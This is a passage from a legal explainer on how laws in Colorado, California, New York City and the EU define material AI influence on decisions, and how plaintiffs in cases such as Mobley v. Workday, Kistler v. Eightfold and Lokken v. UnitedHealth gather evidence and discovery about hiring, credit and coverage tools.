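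These elements closely resemble the rebuttal evidence in Colorado's narrow test. In California, however, they are part of the definition, so a business with a qualified reviewer is outside the regulations from the start and owes applicants no notice, opt-out or appeal under them. In Colorado, a deployer starts out covered and has to produce evidence to be excluded. Before the August draft appeared, *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, complained that Colorado's threshold was "significantly lower" than California's. It proposed presuming that general-purpose AI tools are outside the Act whenever a human keeps full authority, even if that person refers to the output. Authority alone wouldn't satisfy California's test, which also requires the reviewer to do some analysis.

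California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, set no minimum level of AI influence. They define an automated decision system as a computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or facilitates human decision-making about one. This includes tools that only help a recruiter decide, so adding a recruiter to the process does not take a tool outside the definition. The definition can be this broad because the regulations apply existing discrimination law to these tools, and an applicant still has to prove discrimination.

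New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a bias audit and notify candidates before using a tool to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions on hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, that phrase applies only when the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including human judgment. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by having a recruiter weigh the score equally with one other criterion. The employer sets the weights and often doesn't write them down, so an outsider will find it hard to tell whether the recruiter follows them.

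### The European thresholds

The EU AI Act has wording close to Colorado's but uses it in an exemption. Systems intended for recruitment, credit scoring or deciding eligibility for public benefits are normally "high-risk", which brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must have a limited role, such as performing a narrow procedural task, performing a preparatory task, or improving work a person has already completed.

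A system that profiles people is always high-risk, and profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's work performance, reliability or economic situation. Most scoring and ranking tools do this, so adding a reviewer will not exempt them. The developer makes the Article 6(3) assessment before selling the system. The assessment concerns the tool's purpose, so a court can learn little from it about what happened to one applicant.

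Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it much harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on each refusal. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay.

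A woman who was refused a loan asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract with the person. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the lender would not know how the score worked and the agency, which did know, would have no duty to explain it.

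The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. A claimant can obtain this kind of evidence about lenders' general practice more easily than proof of what one loan officer was thinking. The finding also means that a reviewer who nearly always follows the score gives little protection. To fall outside the ruling, reviewers have to depart from the score often enough to show that it doesn't determine the outcome.

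The table applies these laws to a large employer whose AI tool scores every applicant. A trained recruiter with full authority interviews each applicant, scores the interview, and weighs the two scores equally.

| Law | Does it cover the tool? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Probably | The interview did not play a significantly larger role than the AI score |
| California privacy regulations | No | The recruiter's analysis counts as human involvement |
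| California employment regulations | Yes | The tool facilitates a human decision |
| New York City Local Law 144 | No | The AI score does not outweigh the interview score |
| EU AI Act | Yes, as high-risk | It is a recruitment tool that profiles applicants |
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably not | The employer does not draw strongly enough on the AI score |

The August version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* included a sample disclosure for an employer that gives an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. The employer would owe that disclosure only if the score had materially influenced the decision, so the sample gives some support to the view that equal weighting meets Colorado's threshold.

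### From threshold to liability

Meeting Colorado's threshold gives a deployer duties but does not make the decision unlawful. An employer may let software reject applicants without human review, so long as the employer complies with the Act and the software doesn't discriminate. An applicant can't sue an employer for ignoring its duties under the Act, because the Act creates no new private right of action. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure and consumer-rights provisions, and until 2030 must usually give the business 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed.

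The applicant keeps any claims she already had, such as one under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and the employer can't use its compliance with SB 26-189 as a defense. A discrimination claim needs two causal links, and proof of material influence establishes at most one of them, the link from the AI system's output to the decision.

In private lawsuits, the threshold matters mainly under the Act's rules for dividing fault. In a discrimination case under state law, the court divides fault between developer and deployer according to their relative responsibility. The developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool as the developer intended, marketed, configured or contracted for it to be used, and that the tool materially influenced the decision. A developer that sold a tool for ranking applicants could escape liability if an employer decided on its own to use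 the rankings to reject applicants automatically. The developer would have a weaker argument if its software included an auto-reject setting.

Suppose the applicant's loss is $100,000 and the court puts 70 percent of the fault on the developer. The Act does not itself make either company liable for the other's share. If no other law does so and the developer is insolvent, the applicant may recover only $30,000. The Act also generally voids contract clauses in which one company promises in advance to cover the other's discrimination. Federal rules apply instead to any Title VII or federal age claim in the same lawsuit.

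It is unclear whether a plaintiff suing a developer could use the attorney general's presumption. In the plaintiff's favour, the fault-sharing provisions use the same defined term, and the Act authorises the attorney general to clarify that term with presumptions. The developer would answer that the rule exists to determine who owes disclosures, and that a plaintiff in a discrimination case normally has to prove causation herself.

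The fault rules can also lead deployers to contradict themselves. An employer may decide that its tool is a minimal factor and send applicants no notices. If an applicant later sues for discrimination, the employer will want to shift fault to the developer, and to do that it has to argue that the tool materially influenced the decision.

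## Evidence available before discovery

These tests and thresholds all depend on facts about a system the affected person has never seen. She needs discovery to get those facts, but her case reaches discovery only if her complaint already makes AI influence plausible. She therefore has to start with the developer's advertising, the emails she received, and any notices the law requires.

Pleading rules help plaintiffs a little. In the July 2024 order in the Mobley case, Judge Lin noted that a discrimination complaint doesn't have to establish every element the plaintiff must later prove. Plaintiffs can also allege a fact "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but can't confirm it. Federal appeals courts generally accept this when only the defendant has the information, but the plaintiff still needs some basis for the belief. Mobley alleged that Workday's systems "source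 candidates", or find them for employers, but Judge Lin disregarded the allegation because Mobley gave no supporting facts.

### What persuaded the court in Mobley

Some of Mobley's most useful evidence came from Workday's website, where the company offered to "reduce time to hire by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Dispositioning a candidate means assigning a final status, such as rejected. The quotation supported his claim that employers had handed part of the hiring to Workday's software. Workday denies that its software does this, but a judge doesn't resolve factual disputes of that kind when deciding a motion to dismiss. The advertisement is still limited evidence, because it describes what the product can do, and a particular employer may never have switched that feature on.

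Mobley's 100-plus rejections helped to connect the outcomes to Workday because they came from employers in many industries who all used its platform. Judge Lin compared this to 100 qualified applicants with Mobley's traits all being rejected by a single employer. She also mentioned a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements allegedly mirrored the contract work he was already doing there. The company rejected him the next month.

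A run of rejections proves more if similar applicants often succeed. The marketing news site PPC Land (2025) reports that a typical posting draws 250 applications and leads to four to six interviews, which gives each applicant about a 2 percent chance of an interview. At that rate, an applicant would get no interviews from 100 applications about 13 percent of the time (0.98^100), even if no employer used AI. If the chance were 10 percent, the probability of getting none would be about 1 in 38,000. These calculations assume that the outcomes are independent, which they aren't if every employer sees the same badly written résumé. Mobley's details about his degree, certification and work history therefore mattered because they made ordinary bad luck a less likely explanation.

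The plaintiff also had to connect the rejections to race, age and disability. Software could infer his race and approximate age from his résumé, which listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college. He alleged that people with depression and anxiety do worse on the personality tests some employers required. He cited research on biased models and Amazon's abandoned hiring algorithm, which had disadvantaged women. Judge Lin accepted published research on similar practices as support for causation at this stage.

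The same facts did not support every claim. Judge Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, though Mobley may ask to restore them if discovery produces evidence of intent. A California claim that Workday had aided its customers' discrimination failed because Mobley hadn't identified any employer that discriminated or explained how Workday knew about it. It also helps applicants to note where the developer builds and runs its tools. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that such facts later helped connect other claims to California.

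### What a fast rejection shows

The insurer Unum rejected Mobley at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied, so a person or an automated system must have made the decision in that time. A night-time email about an application sent two weeks earlier is much weaker evidence, because a recruiter may have rejected the applicant the previous afternoon and the system may only have sent the email overnight. The Unum timing doesn't rule out a recruiter in another time zone, but automation is the likelier explanation, which is enough for a complaint.

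The timing is very weak evidence of whether the automation was AI. An employer's own fixed rule is just as fast, and an employer that closes a vacancy may reject all the remaining applicants at once. Whether the rejection came from AI or the employer's rule affects whom to sue. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the court has allowed claims against Workday over what its own AI does, but not over screening on criteria that an employer chose. If the employer's own rule caused the rejection, the applicant may still have a claim against the employer.

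An applicant can narrow the possible explanations for a rejection by keeping the job posting, the application form and her answers. If she met every stated minimum and gave no obviously disqualifying answer, a fixed rule becomes a less convincing explanation, though the employer might have set an undisclosed limit on salary expectations. A slow reply doesn't rule out AI, because some employers delay automated rejections to make them seem less abrupt.

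### The reasons a lender must give

Credit applicants start with better information. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The lender must give its principal reasons, and can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

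Some lenders score credit applications first and then have an employee assess those that pass. Regulation B's official commentary requires the reasons in a denial letter to come from the stage that the applicant failed. If every reason is a factor that only the model used, the applicant probably failed at the scoring stage. Often the letter is less informative because both stages use income and debt. Regulation B does not require the lender to identify the stage or disclose that it used AI.

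The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a separate notice when a lender relies at least partly on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually up to four, in order of importance.

Key factors explain the score, while the reasons required by Regulation B explain the lender's decision. A borrower's score might be low mainly because of her card balances, even though the lender refused her because she had just changed jobs. Under the commentary, a lender therefore can't substitute one list for the other. A mismatch between them can suggest that something besides the bureau's score mattered, but it doesn't show what.

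### How stated reasons can miss the model's real drivers

A lender can follow the rules and still give reasons that don't reveal what would have changed the decision. For example, its model might award points for three factors and require 200 points to pass.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for applicants who barely passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | 60 | 75 | 70 |
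| Length of credit history | 50 | 52 | 75 |
| Recent payments | 70 | 73 | 80 |
| Total | 180 | 200 | 225 |

The commentary allows the lender to choose its reasons by comparing the applicant with either people who barely passed or all applicants. She falls furthest behind the first group on debt, by 15 points, and furthest behind the second on credit history, by 25 points. The lender could therefore honestly give either debt or credit history as its main reason.

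Raising her debt score to 75 would have brought her total to 195, still a refusal, whereas raising her history score to 75 would have brought it to 205, enough to pass. The main reason in the letter may therefore not be a but-for cause on its own. The letter also won't show the points, and the commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

Machine-learning models make this harder because the effect of one input can depend on hundreds of others. Lenders often use explanation software that only approximates the model, then translate its results into stock phrases. If a model lowered a borrower's score because of her occupation and the lender chose "insufficient projected income" as the nearest phrase, the borrower would look for an error in her income and not learn that her occupation had lowered her score.

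The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used a similar example in a September 2023 circular, where it warned lenders not to choose the closest item on Regulation B's sample form if that item isn't accurate. In a May 2022 circular, the Bureau said a lender can't excuse inadequate reasons by arguing that its algorithm is too complex to understand. Neither circular binds a court. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a plaintiff should check the status of both circulars before citing them as its current position. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circulars. The Act also allows applicants to sue.

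The borrower will still find it difficult to prove that the reasons were inaccurate without the model. Her best chance is to find a reason that her own records contradict, such as "length of employment" when she has worked for the same company for 12 years. The contradiction might come from a data error rather than a misleading explanation, but either would give her something specific to allege.

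### Treating a hiring score as a consumer report

Rejected job applicants have no general federal right to be told why they were rejected. The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a proposed class action filed in a California state court in January 2026, seek a similar right under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). The statute's definition of a consumer report extends beyond credit files to information about someone's character or "personal characteristics" that an agency supplies for use in employment decisions.

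Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik allege that Eightfold's Match Score, which runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, is part of such a report. If they are right, an employer that intends to reject an applicant because of the report must first give her a copy and a chance to dispute it. Eightfold would also have to show applicants, on request, the information it holds about them and where that information came from. Before suing, an applicant could then get some of the kind of information Mobley had to seek through discovery.

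The theory also avoids much of the argument about causation. Eightfold allegedly supplied reports without first getting employers to certify that they would follow the FCRA's notice and dispute rules. That would violate the Act whether or not the score changed anyone's result. For willful violations, the FCRA allows damages of $100 to $1,000 without proof of financial loss. Influence could still matter in federal court, where plaintiffs need a concrete injury, and the complaint alleges that the reports contributed to the women's rejections.

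The plaintiffs found their first clues in the application process. Kistler applied to PayPal through a web address containing "eightfold.ai/careers", and Bhaumik's sign-in for Microsoft jobs linked to a site that Eightfold controlled. Microsoft sent Bhaumik what the complaint calls an automated rejection two days after one application. Their lawyers used Eightfold's marketing, privacy policy and patent, along with a blog post by one of its engineers, to describe how the score worked. But a web address shows only which platform an employer used, not which features were on, so the plaintiffs still had to allege on information and belief that Eightfold had collected outside data about them and scored them.

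In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports its argument that the FCRA doesn't cover software that analyses information applicants provide for an employer's internal use. Much may therefore depend on where the data comes from. The complaint cites Eightfold's privacy policy as confirmation that the platform takes professional data from LinkedIn, GitHub and other outside sources. It also alleges that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and can use it to evaluate other people. Eightfold's comparison with ordinary office software would be stronger if the score used only the résumé and the job posting.

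The plaintiffs also rely on a 2024 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau circular that applied the FCRA to hiring scores, but the Bureau withdrew it in May 2025, so they will have to win mainly on the statute's wording. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reported on 29 April that the case had moved to federal court and was still at the pleading stage.

### Access rights in Europe

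Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people it covers to a copy of their personal data without suing, normally within a month. That data generally includes any score about them. If the decision falls under Article 22, they must also be given "meaningful information about the logic involved". Since the SCHUFA ruling, a credit agency may have to provide this information when a lender draws strongly on its score.

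The EU Court of Justice explained what that information must include in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough.

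The Court suggested that a company could instead explain to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. For example, it might tell the borrower in the table that another 20 points would have been enough, and which changes would have earned them. This is much closer to but-for causation than a list of reasons under Regulation B. But it mainly concerns the output, so if a lender's employee also considered the application, the borrower would still need evidence of how that person would have responded to a better score.

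Companies often answer these requests by claiming trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that an Austrian rule generally denying access when trade secrets were at stake was incompatible with the GDPR. Even so, a person may have to spend months in proceedings and still receive only part of the explanation.

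The right to an explanation is also narrower than the right to a copy. If a recruiter makes a real assessment and does not draw strongly on the score, the applicant can obtain her score under Article 15 but has no right to an explanation of the logic behind it.

### Colorado's 30-day notice

From 2027, a Colorado Act will require deployers to disclose some of what Mobley and Kistler had to infer. A deployer must notify people before it uses a covered tool, though a prominent link or posting is enough. If the tool materially influences a decision against someone, the deployer then has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it.

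The notice must also explain how to request the tool's name, version number and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The version number may be especially valuable because a later test on a different version could produce a different score. The Act doesn't expressly require the deployer to disclose the score itself, the cut-off or the applicant's rank. The deployer can withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it has done so. Unlike the EU ruling, the Act doesn't require the disputed material to go to a judge.

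A lender can combine this notice with its federal one if the combined notice meets both sets of requirements. A Colorado borrower should therefore learn that a tool influenced the refusal, which Regulation B alone doesn't require the lender to disclose.

A notice that describes the tool's role could strongly support a complaint, since the deployer wrote it. But some deployers may send the same cautious wording to everyone, which would make the notice less informative. The absence of a notice is also ambiguous, because the deployer may not have used AI, may have decided that the output was a minimal factor, or may have ignored the law.

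### Steps for an affected person

1. Check the deadlines first. A federal employment discrimination charge is usually due within 180 or 300 days of the rejection, depending on the state. Requests for information can use up most of that time, and waiting for an answer doesn't generally extend it.
2. Save the job posting or loan offer, the completed application, the web addresses and every email with its time and time zone. These records can identify the platform and show how quickly the answer came, but they rarely distinguish AI from a fixed rule.
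3. Save dated copies of the developer's marketing, privacy policy, patents and technical posts, and any bias audit published under New York City's law. They describe the product in general, and the employer may have used an older version or left the relevant feature off.
4. List every application made through the same platform, including the successful ones, with the employer, qualifications and result. Even a long list of rejections concerns one person, and a defendant can blame the competition or the résumé.
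5. After a credit refusal, request the specific reasons within 60 days and compare them with the FCRA key factors and personal records. The reasons may be accurate without revealing which one decided the application.
6. Ask any consumer reporting agency named in a notice for its file. In hiring, it is also worth asking the developer, but a company that takes Eightfold's position will probably reply that the FCRA doesn't apply to it.
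7. Where the GDPR applies, request both the data and an explanation of the logic, and take a trade-secret refusal to the data protection authority. The company may answer that a person made the decision, which is hard to disprove without its internal records.
8. For Colorado decisions from 2027, use the notice to request the tool's name, version and data sources, and ask for human review. A new review may correct the result, but it won't establish what the first reviewer would have done without the output.
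9. Write to both the deployer and the developer, identifying the application and asking them to preserve the score, settings and logs. The letter makes it harder for them to claim later that they didn't expect a dispute, but it can't recover data they have already deleted.

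## Discovery from deployers and developers

A plaintiff whose complaint survives a motion to dismiss can demand the AI system's scores, settings and logs, rather than guess at its role from rejection emails. How much she gets depends on what she has to prove and on who holds the records. In March 2026, a federal court in Minnesota granted the Lokken families much of the information they sought about nH Predict, the insurer's care-prediction tool, but not its source code. In May, a federal court in California refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests or its customers' applicant data.

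### What a party can demand

Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can obtain information that is relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. The information doesn't have to be admissible at trial. Under the standard in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the party seeking the information must first make a threshold showing of relevance. The party resisting must then show that the material is irrelevant or too burdensome to produce.

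To judge proportionality, the court weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the material would help enough to justify the cost. The access factor favors someone challenging an AI decision, because the other side has nearly all the records. Her request is less likely to be proportionate if it covers every document about a tool that thousands of employees use.

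Rule 34 allows a party to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" documents and data in an opponent's "possession, custody, or control", which is useful when the evidence is software. A company can control records it doesn't hold. In California's federal courts, control means a legal right to obtain the records on demand, while in New York's federal courts the practical ability to get them is enough. An employer whose recruiting records sit on a developer's servers would normally control them under either test, because it can download them or ask for a copy.

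Rule 34 applies only to the parties, so the plaintiff has to subpoena anyone else under Rule 45. If a recipient objects, the plaintiff may have to contest the objection in a court near that recipient. An applicant who sues a developer over tools that a hundred employers used could face a hundred of these disputes.

### UnitedHealth's account of its tool

UnitedHealth Group says in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. According to the company, the tool estimates such things as how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility and what help the patient will need afterwards, so that care coordinators can plan the discharge. The company says that naviHealth, its subsidiary that manages care after a hospital stay, has about 2,000 of these coordinators, including nurses and physical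 therapists, who can approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator can't determine that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians and, according to the company, apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool.

Coordinators do use the tool to help set the dates on which they check whether a patient still qualifies for the facility, though UnitedHealth says the schedule ultimately depends on the coordinators' clinical judgment. Suppose the tool predicts a 16-day stay, and the coordinator therefore schedules a check for day 15 instead of day 22. A physician might then make a careful, independent decision to end coverage a week earlier than anyone would otherwise have considered it. The contract claim may not cover that kind of influence, because a physician still made the decision. To find it, a plaintiff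 would need to request the review dates and predicted discharge dates as well as the denials.

In August 2025, UnitedHealth asked to split discovery so that the first stage would address whether the tool had replaced physicians, after which the company would seek summary judgment. UnitedHealth later denied having meant to limit the first stage to the named plaintiffs, but the March order quotes that limit from the company's motion.

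Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who handles pretrial disputes in the case, refused the proposed split and ordered discovery on the whole potential class from the start. If physicians really made every decision, an early ruling would have saved both sides a great deal of money. By February 2026, UnitedHealth had gathered nearly 38,000 documents to review and had produced almost 55,000 pages.

She was probably right, because a few patients' files are unlikely to show whether the physician made the decision or only signed it. To find out, the families need to know about caseloads, training, targets, and what happened to staff who departed from the predictions. UnitedHealth keeps that information in general records that cover many patients.

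### The seven requests in Lokken

On 9 March 2026, Judge Elkins ruled on seven categories of request and gave UnitedHealth 21 days to comply.

| Category | What she ordered | What she refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies on post-hospital claims | Policies, procedures and training for skilled nursing facilities from January 2017; all documents discussing or analysing nH Predict | Records from rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals; documents on compliance with general medical standards |
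| Development and use of nH Predict | Documents on its design, goals, approval and use; the names of the people involved | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind the tool |
| Acquisition and finances | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-hospital claims, and on projected savings from those claims | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Documents on government investigations of nH Predict or other AI used on post-hospital claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms and AI tools |
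| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline, from November 2017, of the coordinators and medical directors who make care recommendations | The same records for all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| Staff who ended coverage | Names and contact details of the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 potential class members; the names of everyone who trained staff on the tool | The names of the staff involved for the entire class |

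UnitedHealth objected to producing anything from before July 2019, when it started using nH Predict. Judge Elkins held that any change in the company's practices when it adopted the tool was directly relevant. She cited a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

These older records show how the company decided claims without the tool. But naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time as the tool arrived, so a rise in denials after July 2019 could come from new staff or new policies. A later change might better separate the tool's effect from these other causes. UnitedHealth says that since May 2023 coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorisation, the approval a patient needs before admission. The families could compare prior authorisation decisions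 before and after that month, though new Medicare coverage rules that applied from January 2024 would limit the period they could use.

The court refused the families records from other kinds of facility partly because of how they argued. UnitedHealth filed a sworn declaration that it did not use nH Predict in rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, and the families had no evidence to contradict it. They might have done better to accept the declaration and argue that it made the records relevant. The records could show how the same company treated admissions in the same years without the tool, much as the 2017 records do for an earlier period. Patients in those facilities differ from nursing-facility patients, so the families would probably have needed a statistician to explain how to compare them fairly.

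Judge Elkins denied discovery of the source code because it was irrelevant to the contract claims, not because it was a trade secret. If the policy promised that physicians would decide, the code can't show whether they did. The design documents might show this, so she allowed discovery into whether the company had designed the tool "to supplant physician decision-making". An applicant claiming age discrimination would have a stronger argument for obtaining the data and rules, because they could reveal why older people score lower.

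Financial and incentive records also bear on who decided. A forecast that the tool would shorten stays by a set number of days would suggest that management expected staff to follow the tool. A bonus for keeping stays close to the predictions would be stronger evidence of this.

The sample of 300 class members was a compromise, because UnitedHealth said that identifying everyone involved would mean naming thousands of current and former employees. If the parties choose the 300 at random, they can estimate proportions across the class, such as the share of denials in which a physician spoke to the patient's facility, to within about six percentage points. If UnitedHealth or the families choose them, the sample may be much less informative.

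The case has not reached trial. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), Judge Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint on 1 September and gave the families until 14 October to disclose their experts.

### Finding out which employers used the AI

Mobley's lawyers faced an earlier problem than the Lokken families, since they didn't know which of Workday's customers had switched on its AI features. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Re Hiredscore Dispute* (29 July 2025), Judge Lin partly addressed this by requiring Workday to list the customers that had enabled AI features from HiredScore, a company it bought in 2024. HR Dive reported that she did so even though Workday had acquired the technology after Mobley sued. HiredScore's features may score people quite differently from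 Workday's own Candidate Skills Match. According to PPC Land's *workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*, she left that issue until Workday could ask her to break up the group of age claimants.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025), issued a month later, explains how the list would work. Workday would give an outside administrator the names of employers that had used any of its AI features since September 2020. The administrator would compare those names with the employers each person had applied to. Judge Lin would resolve disputes about whether a customer had used the features, and Workday would pay for a second check if the list proved incomplete. The parties would then ask the employers whether the tools had recommended each person who joined.

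An employer might have used a feature for only some vacancies, so an applicant also needs to find out when and for which job postings it was on.

The plaintiffs received a customer list on 7 October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any employers by mid-January. In *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. The lawyers had also apparently left whole volumes of Workday's documents unopened for months.

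### Privilege for bias tests

The Mobley plaintiffs also asked for the data, code and results from Workday's bias tests. Workday claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice but not the facts behind them. The plaintiffs replied that the test code and data were technical work by data scientists, and that involving a lawyer did not change this.

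On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled for Workday. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that she found "more than mere direction" by Workday's attorneys, who had curated the test data. The overall purpose was legal advice, not business, and Workday had not given the material to a regulator.

She relied on a 2004 decision from Georgia, *Suboh v. BellSouth*, which Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* discusses. Under that decision, raw data isn't privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can be. For example, a lawyer might select 40,000 applications for engineering jobs and compare the labels given to applicants over and under 40. The applications are facts, but choosing engineering jobs and that age split could reveal which claim the lawyer was worried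 about.

The plaintiffs argued that even if the privilege applied, Workday had given it up by advertising its testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", failing to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024, and showing some HiredScore test data to an outside auditor. Judge Beeler held that Workday did not give up the privilege by mentioning outside the lawsuit that the tests existed. Workday had not argued in court that the tests showed its tools to be fair, and Houston Harbaugh, which advises defendants, warns that doing so would put the privilege at risk. Judge Lin let the privilege ruling stand on 24 June, though courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

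The best argument for the ruling is that it encourages companies to look for bias. A developer that expects to hand every result to its opponents may test less often, or choose tests it's likely to pass. Its lawyers also can't give useful advice about a disparity that nobody has measured. And privilege protects only the company's own analysis, so in principle the plaintiffs can collect applicant records and run their own.

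In the Workday case, the same order denied the plaintiffs both the bias tests and the applicant records. According to Favro, in *AI Governance*, Judge Beeler thought the tests had "probative value" but were "not the best evidence" of disparate impact. Real applicants' results would probably be better evidence. Employers may also be unable to get a developer's test results, and Strydom advises them not to assume they will have those results to defend their own decisions.

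Developers have other reasons to test, which also weakens the incentive argument. They need to know that a product works before they sell it, and their customers in New York City may need a published bias audit. The privilege is easiest to justify when the plaintiff's expert can get the raw data, or access to the tool, and repeat the measurement independently. A court that protects the lawyers' analysis should therefore be more willing to order disclosure of the data or access to the tool.

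Plaintiffs can still seek tests that engineers ran for business reasons. Favro contrasts the Workday ruling with one in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, where the court found that a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs was a business document and that the lawyers' apparent involvement didn't make it privileged. In a hiring case, the equivalent might be a test that the product team used to decide whether to release a new version. The defendant normally has to list the documents it withholds as privileged, and the plaintiff can use that list to ask who commissioned each test and what the company did with the result.

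### Applicant data that neither company would produce

Workday avoided producing its customers' applicant data because of its standard contract. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) quotes the clause, under which the customer "owns all right, title and interest to its Customer Content". Workday may disclose that content if the law requires it, and the plaintiffs argued that a court order would count as such a requirement. Judge Beeler disagreed that this gave Workday control of the data, since Workday had no right to obtain it on demand and its customers could go to court to stop a disclosure. The exception therefore didn't help the plaintiffs, because the court would order Workday to produce the data only if Workday already had control of it.

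By then the plaintiffs had subpoenaed some employers, several of which told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Workday, however, said that the records belonged to its customers. Judge Beeler encouraged the parties to work it out together.

Judge Lin then sent back the question of whether Workday possessed the data, since Rule 34 covers possession as well as control and the data was on Workday's servers. Strydom reports that in July 2026 the court decided that Workday did not possess it either, because the data was in separate, password-protected customer accounts that the contract prohibited Workday from freely accessing.

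That ruling rules out Workday as a source but should make it easier to get the data from employers. If Workday lacks control because the data belongs to the employers, an employer can hardly resist a subpoena by claiming that Workday controls it. Rule 45 uses the same words, "possession, custody, or control". The simplest solution may be for the subpoena to ask the employer to authorise Workday to export the scores, labels and timestamps. This would give Workday its customer's consent and save the employer most of the technical work. The 2025 plan would also help, because it let people who joined the case sign a release allowing employers to disclose their application records.

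Some records, such as Workday's history of model versions, may not belong to the customers. A plaintiff should request these separately from the applicant files, so that an objection about customer data doesn't delay both.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November in which Workday opposed a class action and asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argued that for the overwhelming majority of them "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications. It also said that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age because the data obtained in discovery contained no ages. Much of the missing evidence on scoring is probably in the accounts that Workday did not have to open, but the plaintiffs' slow start on subpoenas also contributed to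 the gap.

Even with the employers' records, an expert may have to estimate applicants' ages from graduation years or work histories, because many employers don't ask for a date of birth. People who join the case can supply their own ages, but a comparison also requires the ages of younger applicants who didn't join.

Workday also argues that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, whatever software the employer used. Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

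The plaintiffs did obtain Workday's own workforce filings. These include its EEO-1 reports, in which larger employers count their employees by job category, race and sex, and documents relating to the federal office that oversees government contractors. Workday uses its AI tools in its own hiring, so Judge Beeler found the filings relevant to whether the company knew of possible disparities. However, they're a poor substitute for applicant records, because an EEO-1 report counts a company's employees but not the applicants it rejected, and it doesn't give the employees' ages.

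### Trade secrets, source code and test access

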